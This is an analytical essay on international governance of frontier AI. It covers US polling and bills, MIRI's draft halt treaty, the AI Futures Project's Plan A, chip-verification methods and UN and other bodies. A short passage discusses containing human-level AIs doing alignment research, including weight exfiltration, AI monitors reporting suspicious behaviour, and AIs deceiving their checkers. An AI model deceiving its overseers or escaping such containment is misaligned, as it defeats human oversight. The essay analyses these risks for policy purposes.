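Concern also rises with age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 or older. Older people also care more about American leadership in AI, so the most concerned voters may be among the hardest to persuade that the United States should slow down before China does.

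The Future of Life Institute wants to turn this alarm into a ban on developing superintelligence. Its open statement of October 2025, which has more than 100,000 signatures, calls for the ban to last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. The second condition gives the public a kind of veto, but it would be hard to apply because, as the June survey shows, a majority can depend heavily on the alternative offered in the question. On 4 December 2026 the institute published a model law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed systems with dangerous abilities and would ban the most dangerous ones. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it combines the two policies that the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between.

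### Holding a view and voting on it

Politicians have more reason to act on an opinion if ignoring it might lose them an election. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine. In late May and early June, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI, leaving only about 2% who both expected extinction and listed AI.

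People who leave AI off a list of two priorities may still care about it. They may find rent and medical bills more urgent, or see no difference between the candidates on AI. Such differences can be hard to find. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). By late September, Cappelletti reports, potential candidates were rushing to publish their own AI plans.

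The November midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, fit this pattern. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Legislators may conclude that they can regulate AI without losing their seats, even if few voters would punish them for not regulating it.

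### The bills before Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
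- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluations and the power to block a model are closer to the standards voters preferred in June than to a general ban. The main powers in all three proposals are domestic, but the Sanders–Casar bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries.

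Domestic laws could still make a treaty easier. A government that promised to limit AI would need the legal power to make private companies comply. Inspectors already working inside those companies could supply some of the evidence of compliance that other countries would want. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth would also give a president something specific to offer in return for a similar limit in China.

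None of these bills is law, and any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto a new version. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Because every state has two senators, the senators from the 17 smallest states, with about 7% of the country's population, could in theory block a treaty. These states don't vote as a bloc, but a proposal can have majority support in a national poll and still fall far short of two-thirds in the Senate. Even after the Democrats' victory in November, a treaty would need Republican votes, so the 49% of Republicans who favoured shared standards may matter more than the 55% of all voters.

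In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan, a conservative president, had negotiated with Gorbachev. The treaty included inspections at missile sites. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 in favour and 51 against, although polls that year found that clear majorities of the public supported it. Many opponents argued that other countries could carry out small tests without being detected. Public support could also fail to get an AGI treaty approved if senators doubted that inspectors would catch a hidden training run.

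Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule because an agreement can also bind the United States under international law if simple majorities in both houses approve it, or sometimes on the president's authority alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a vote in Congress, and Trump later withdrew. Senate approval makes a commitment harder to dismiss as one president's policy, but doesn't make it permanent. In 2019 Trump withdrew from the Reagan–Gorbachev treaty, which the Senate had approved.

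### Bargaining at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that leaders negotiate with foreign governments and with people at home at the same time. Each side has a "win-set", the range of agreements it could get approved at home. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

Suppose negotiators rate the strictness of inspections from 0 to 10. If the Senate would approve only a treaty rated 6 or higher, and China's leaders would accept no more than a 5, no deal is possible, even if the idea of a treaty is popular in both countries. If better monitoring technology persuaded senators that a 4 was enough, any treaty from 4 to 5 could pass. General alarm about AI may persuade a president to start talks, but it helps close a deal only if it changes which terms people will accept.

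Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a leader signs an agreement in good faith and then can't get it approved. Bill Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. If the Chinese government feared the same outcome, it would have reason to withhold concessions until it knew an American president had the votes.

A narrow win-set can also help in bargaining. An American negotiator who can credibly say that the Senate would reject weak inspections may get stronger ones. Widespread fear of AI could weaken the negotiator's position if it led China to believe that the American public would accept almost any agreement.

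## Two draft agreements: a halt to superintelligence and a slowdown to 2040

Two American research groups have drafted terms that negotiators could start from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project would let AI advance under supervision to about the level of the ablest humans, hold it there, and permit superintelligence only around 2040. Both plans begin with a deal between the United States and China, and both depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. They differ most over AGI. MIRI wants to stop before any AI can automate AI research, which would probably rule out AGI too. The AI Futures Project wants to build AGI and use it to work on making superintelligence safe.

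### What MIRI would limit

MIRI's draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. It reworks an earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which relied on a strong central authority. The new version leaves most of the checking to the United States and China. The revised text, which appeared in a conference volume in July 2026, keeps the same limits on training. They apply to the total number of computing operations in a training run:

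| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement's technical staff could exempt safe projects such as self-driving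 cars or medical tools.

A limit on computing power soon becomes less effective if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, too small to need approval, could produce a model as capable as one trained at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit today.

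The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would class each topic as controlled, meaning they review the work, or banned, meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they admit that intelligence agencies might miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. The research restrictions are the weakest part of the draft, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect research.

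### Who would run the halt, and what happens to those who refuse

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, watch how their owners use them, test models and update the limits. Its director-general could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

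The council must approve every "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site, by consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. MIRI's version would work well against smaller countries but badly between the superpowers, the two countries that matter most. They would have to rely on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites and on their own spies.

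Other states could join, which would let them keep their AI chips, buy new ones and use them under supervision. They could propose amendments, which the council could ignore. States that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear plants.

If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, freeze its assets, and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or there was no time to try them, the draft would let any member sabotage the project with a cyberattack or destroy its hardware by force. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.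 Afterwards it would face the same threat of force as any other outsider.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries might first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing the inspections.

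### Plan A's timetable

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story with more than a dozen technical supplements, in July 2026. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, places it "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". The project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the plan's main methods as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

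Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, gives this sequence:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States proposes joint regulation and China agrees. They take control of the chip supply, find existing chips and move them into monitored data centres |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
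| 2033 | Governments start paying a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 per person a year, as AI takes over most office jobs |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million, adjusted for falling prices |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at the level of top human geniuses, and these AIs work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI that they are sure is aligned control of the most dangerous powers, including nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

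The dividend grows 64-fold in two years because the plan ties it to the production of computing power, which rises steeply in the story. The authors also expect the whole economy to grow by more than 100% in some years. No country has sustained growth anywhere near that, so the figures are best read as illustrating how much wealth the authors think there would be to share. The monitoring could still be worthwhile if growth were far slower, but compensating people who lost their jobs would be harder.

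The plan relies on an unusually wise American government. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". China, by contrast, agrees out of self-interest. It shares many of the United States' fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* mainly argues that a plan can't test whether a policy would survive politics if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Friedman notes that *AI 2040* itself gives Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. This is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast, but it matters less if governments are looking for a plan in a crisis, which is when *AI 2040* expects them to need one.

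### How inspectors would check

Neither plan would require inspectors to understand everything a rival's computers were doing. They would start with the hardware, which is expensive, specialised and comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. In general terms, the checks would work like this:

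1. Owners declare their chips, and governments compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records.
2. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites through satellite images, electricity use and informants.
3. Owners move their chips into declared data centres if they aren't in one already.
4. Inspectors and sensors there check what the chips are doing. For example, they can measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.
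5. Other inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site.

Network traffic can help distinguish training a model from running one, because chips that train a model together usually have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Slowing the connections between chips can therefore make large-scale training impractical while still letting people use existing models.

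MIRI would allow anyone to keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside declared sites. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful training operations a second, so the time that 16 of them would need to reach the banned level is:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years

Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in about a week. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper one in less than three hours, which is why inspectors would go to the biggest sites first. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find any site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their text gives members 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit of 16,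 but their timetable doesn't have the smallest ones registered until the second year. They also estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so inspectors couldn't trace some chips through sales records.

Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and it assumes that a cheating government hides the rest. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, at a time when the world has some 200 million. Under MIRI's agreement this would be a disaster, because so many chips could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about half an hour. Plan A can tolerate it for longer because the supervised projects keep advancing with perhaps 200 times as many chips. It calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan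 A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that their uncertainty is substantial.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Chips, training operations, and researchers in restricted fields | Chips, and what they are doing |
| Who inspects | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Each country's auditors, at the other's sites |
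| What stays secret | Military and commercial data, test details, banned research | The models' weights, but not the research behind them |
| Undetected computing power it tolerates | 16 H100s in one place, with no overall allowance | About 1.5% of existing chips |

Secrecy would be hard to negotiate in both cases. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could examine training data and code on site but couldn't take away any storage devices, and military data centres could have more sensors and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, so the draft protects secrets much better from the public and third countries than from the other superpower.

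Plan A would need monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet, and it estimates that engineers could have this ready in one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with what the companies spend on chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also outlines workable ways to verify international agreements on AI. Verification looks harder for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons, where governments would strongly resist inspection. In this respect an AGI treaty may be easier to verify than the ban on autonomous weapons that most Americans favoured in the Maryland surveys. Harack adds that research now could make later inspections cheaper and less of a security risk. The American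 think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

### How each plan answers the race argument

Both groups agree that a country that slows down alone achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Their draft is therefore meant to cover every country, by force if necessary.

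MIRI describes the race as a coordination problem, since nobody gains from building a machine that escapes control. That makes it a stag hunt, in which each side mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back. This description is right if both governments share MIRI's view of the danger. But if one thinks it could control superintelligence, it has a strong motive to cheat, and a halt makes cheating more rewarding because everyone else has stopped.

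Plan A is meant for governments that expect each other to cheat. Neither side falls behind by complying, because the ceiling rises for both at the same time. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable the data centres the other had built since the deal began, either through remote switches or because they stood in a third country. American data centres might be in Mongolia, for instance, and Chinese ones in Canada. MIRI's paper mentions similar devices but leaves them out of its draft agreement.

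The race could also move from AI to the economy. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold within ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. A deal that started with chips would by then cover much of the world's industry, and each extension would add a possible source of dispute between the two governments.

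### Whether to build AGI on the way

The main reason to prefer Plan A is that agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years. Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its own deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If that risk stayed constant, only about one such deal in seven would survive for thirty years. An agreement might become more stable as governments got used to it, but a halt that needs decades to work is still a large risk.

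Plan A would instead use the time to have human-level AIs do billions of years' worth of alignment research. They would work inside data centres with connections too slow to let a model's weights escape, while other companies' AIs watched them and reported anything suspicious to people. Plan A does not expect these precautions to contain a superintelligence, so it calls for a pause before building one.

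Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment, and that more capable ones may already be too dangerous to use. They have a point, because the plan needs AIs that can do original alignment research but can't deceive the people and machines checking their work. MIRI's critics reply that a ban on research would also slow the work that might make it possible to lift the ban.

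The AI Futures Project is less committed to Plan A than this dispute suggests. Plan A briefly describes an alternative, "Plan S", in which governments shut down AI development for much longer. In its discussion of the plan, the project told a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The two groups want much the same controls on chips and disagree mostly about what to do once those controls are in place.

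### What citizens would give up

Under MIRI's agreement, people would keep today's chatbots but go without more capable general models during the halt. Few people would have to hand over any hardware. Investors in AI companies would lose a great deal of money, many researchers would need new work, and scientists would lose the freedom to publish on some subjects. Americans would also give up their country's lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues admit.

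Plan A would require less of the public at first and much more later. People would have to accept foreign auditors in their country's data centres, then the loss of most office jobs in exchange for a dividend, and finally AI control of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch.

None of the polls described earlier asked about either plan. MIRI's halt resembles the ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, where most voters preferred safety standards. Plan A seems closer to public opinion, since more Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. But many people already expect AI to destroy jobs, and a plan to destroy jobs on purpose could lose their support as soon as opponents described it.

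### Better algorithms

Rendall and colleagues objected that better algorithms could make any limit on hardware useless, and this objection applies to both plans. MIRI's plan would restrict research into such algorithms. Plan A would also slow algorithmic progress, by steering companies towards gains from more computing power, but it would require the ideas behind frontier AI to be public.

One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that open research would help someone find and publish such a method, and wanted security clearances and criminal penalties instead. Kokotajlo's side replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system was safe. Another participant added that secrecy would leave the discovery with the American and Chinese governments, and each could then use it without the other knowing. Fudenberg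 and Koh's model gives some support for openness, since pacing in the model is harder to sustain if developers can hide their progress. But an agreement could require companies to disclose what they are training without requiring them to publish the method.

A more immediate problem with MIRI's draft is that it controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models. In August 2025, its authors doubted that those models could contribute much to AI research. By July 2026, according to the AI company staff's statement, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research. If they were right, inspectors would also need to check what existing models were being used for. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would become harder as AI improved, and might become impossible.

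### The risk of war

MIRI's draft would authorise attacks on a country that had not attacked anyone. It invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that a training run counts as one. The promise not to retaliate would bind only members, so it would not restrain the country under attack. If that country had nuclear weapons, attacking it to enforce the agreement could be as dangerous as the violation itself.

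Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would use force anyway, and that written rules would at least require them to try other means first, explain themselves publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face the same threat. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could itself provoke an attack, which supports the claim that doing nothing is also dangerous. But explicit permission could make an attack easier to justify on poor evidence. The council would review the evidence only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

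Plan A's remote switches are a less violent way to stop a member that breaks the deal, but they would not affect chips that inspectors had never found.

### Concentrated power

Critics of both plans fear that the power to monitor chips and researchers would outlast the emergency. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this power, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near. But it does little to reassure countries outside the council, which would depend on two governments instead of a few companies.

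The surveillance objection is easier to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could organise that in secret, so governments would not need to monitor people's homes. The argument holds only while training requires so much computing power, which is another reason both groups want to slow algorithmic progress.

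The online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem. Plan A explains in detail how both governments would see all the computing power, but it has no real procedure for deciding what to do with it. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock leaves the existing limits in place, which is what its authors want. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling, and they would be more tempted to hold out for a better deal as the sums at stake grew.

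A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also doubted that the American government would leave such dangerous technology with private companies when it could take them over. If the government took over the companies, the plan would lose one of its main protections against concentrated power.

### Delayed benefits

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deprive people of useful inventions. They would permit AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, as long as this didn't make AI more generally capable. They say many experts put the chance of human extinction at about 10%, and they think even that is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology.

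Plan A's supporters claim that most of the benefits would still come quickly. Astral Codex Ten imagines a cure for cancer by 2035, under a plan that opponents would call a slowdown. But this compares Plan A with the progress expected by people who doubt superintelligence, and they don't expect a cure by 2035 either. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects superintelligence soon, yet writes that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. For them, it would mean foreign inspectors, a slower industry and permanent friction with China, to prevent something they don't think is about to happen.

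## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI, and the agencies proposed beyond them

No existing international body could carry out the inspections that MIRI and the AI Futures Project want. The United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, China has founded an organisation in Shanghai, and the Council of Europe has a treaty that is not yet in force. None of these can inspect a data centre, license a developer or forbid a training run, and none has the full support of both the United States and China.

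| | What it does | United States | China | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses research and reports once a year | Voted against appointing its members | Voted in favour | Preliminary report published |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings governments together for up to two days a year | Calls it an overreach | Supports it | Met in July; meets again in May 2027 |
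| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes cooperation on AI | Not a member | Founder and host | 29 countries have signed its founding agreement |
| Council of Europe convention | Commits members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Not in force |

### The UN panel

According to Minkara, the panel began as a recommendation from an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) settled the details. The panel has 40 members, who serve three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Two members are American and two are Chinese, and the co-chairs are the Canadian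 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a policy's effects but is not supposed to recommend one. UN News (2026) calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory". The General Assembly also excluded military AI from the scope of both the panel and the dialogue. This is a serious gap for AGI governance, because states race partly for military advantage, and the publics in the seven-country experiment wanted international rules most for military AI.

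The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. Bengio said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

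The AI panel works faster than its usual model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard to disown. The AI panel doesn't need anyone's approval, so governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike. It also has little money, because the General Assembly told the UN to support it from existing resources. The rest of its funding has come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

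A panel without powers could still make a joint pause more likely if it brought governments closer to agreement on how dangerous AI is. So far the panel has written that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a statement that both alarmed and unworried governments could accept without changing their views.

### Two days in Geneva

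The first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. They didn't vote on anything. Instead the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

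- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries are very unequal in computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four is about limiting the most capable systems, and the list includes no prohibitions, although civil society groups had asked for them. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes these requests, including one for a prohibition on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

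Many UN members have other priorities. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for a fair part in shaping AI's future. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Many of these governments want more AI, and they want it sooner. The high attendance in Geneva is good evidence that countries want a say over AI, but not that they want to slow it down.

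The next dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue on their present terms. It could give them more to do, but it can't impose limits on AI developers, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Binding limits would require a treaty, or a Security Council resolution that the United States or China could veto.

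### Why the United States objects

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, so the United States didn't force a vote. A month later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

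In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because the list included a Russian expert. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

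The American delegate cited sovereignty and said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She didn't want it to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Kratsios (2026) gave fuller reasons that month in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI rules must be local because they should serve particular people, that centralised control makes tyranny more likely, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. He was also promoting a programme to export American AI to the governments in his audience. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes him calling existential risk an "ideological fixation".

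The panel can only publish reports, so the complaint that the UN wants to dictate AI policy makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to. Kratsios also described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". That description fits most arms control, but the United States has ratified such treaties when the other side also gave something up.

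The point about strategic competition is harder to answer, because many supporters of a treaty also believe that the leader in AI will gain a great advantage. The American government concludes from this that it should protect its lead from international bodies. Anyone trying to persuade it otherwise would probably do better to argue that AI endangers the leader too, a claim Kratsios dismisses.

The position is somewhat flexible. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but said it was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). Opposition to global institutions also does not rule out direct talks with Beijing.

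### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The organisation is outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the ceremony.

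China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance in AI, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Even if its members gave it the power to limit frontier AI, most frontier AI would be outside its authority. By the UN panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, against China's 15%. The organisation is more likely to matter as a place where countries that use Chinese AI agree on standards for it, in competition with the American export programme.

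### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it is at least four short. The United States signed under President Biden, and ratification looks unlikely under his successor.

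The convention doesn't cover national defence, and members needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. Members can apply its principles to private companies directly, as the EU and Norway have said they will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so a member that chose weak measures would do little to govern most frontier development.

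These gaps made the convention easier to sign. An AGI treaty would have to cover companies and national security, so the 21 signatures are weak evidence of how many governments would accept it.

### What made nuclear inspection possible

The advisory body that proposed the UN panel also considered an agency that could monitor and enforce rules on AI. In 2024 it decided not to recommend one yet, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. People who want such an agency usually cite the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model.

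Nuclear inspection took decades to establish. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA opened in 1957, mainly on the promise of sharing civilian nuclear technology. Most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to admit inspectors, in return for access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

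Nuclear inspection is mostly bookkeeping. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. Their agreed threshold is the amount with which a country might be able to make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that much weapon-ready material goes missing, they aim to notice within about a month.

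This system works much better for declared material than for secret programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were regularly visiting its declared sites. Governments then negotiated stronger rules, which gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites in countries that accepted the rules.

### Where AI differs

AI chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because they are scarce, physical and countable. But a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it ever did, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls to about a third each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, the 8 kg would shrink to about 33 grams in five years.

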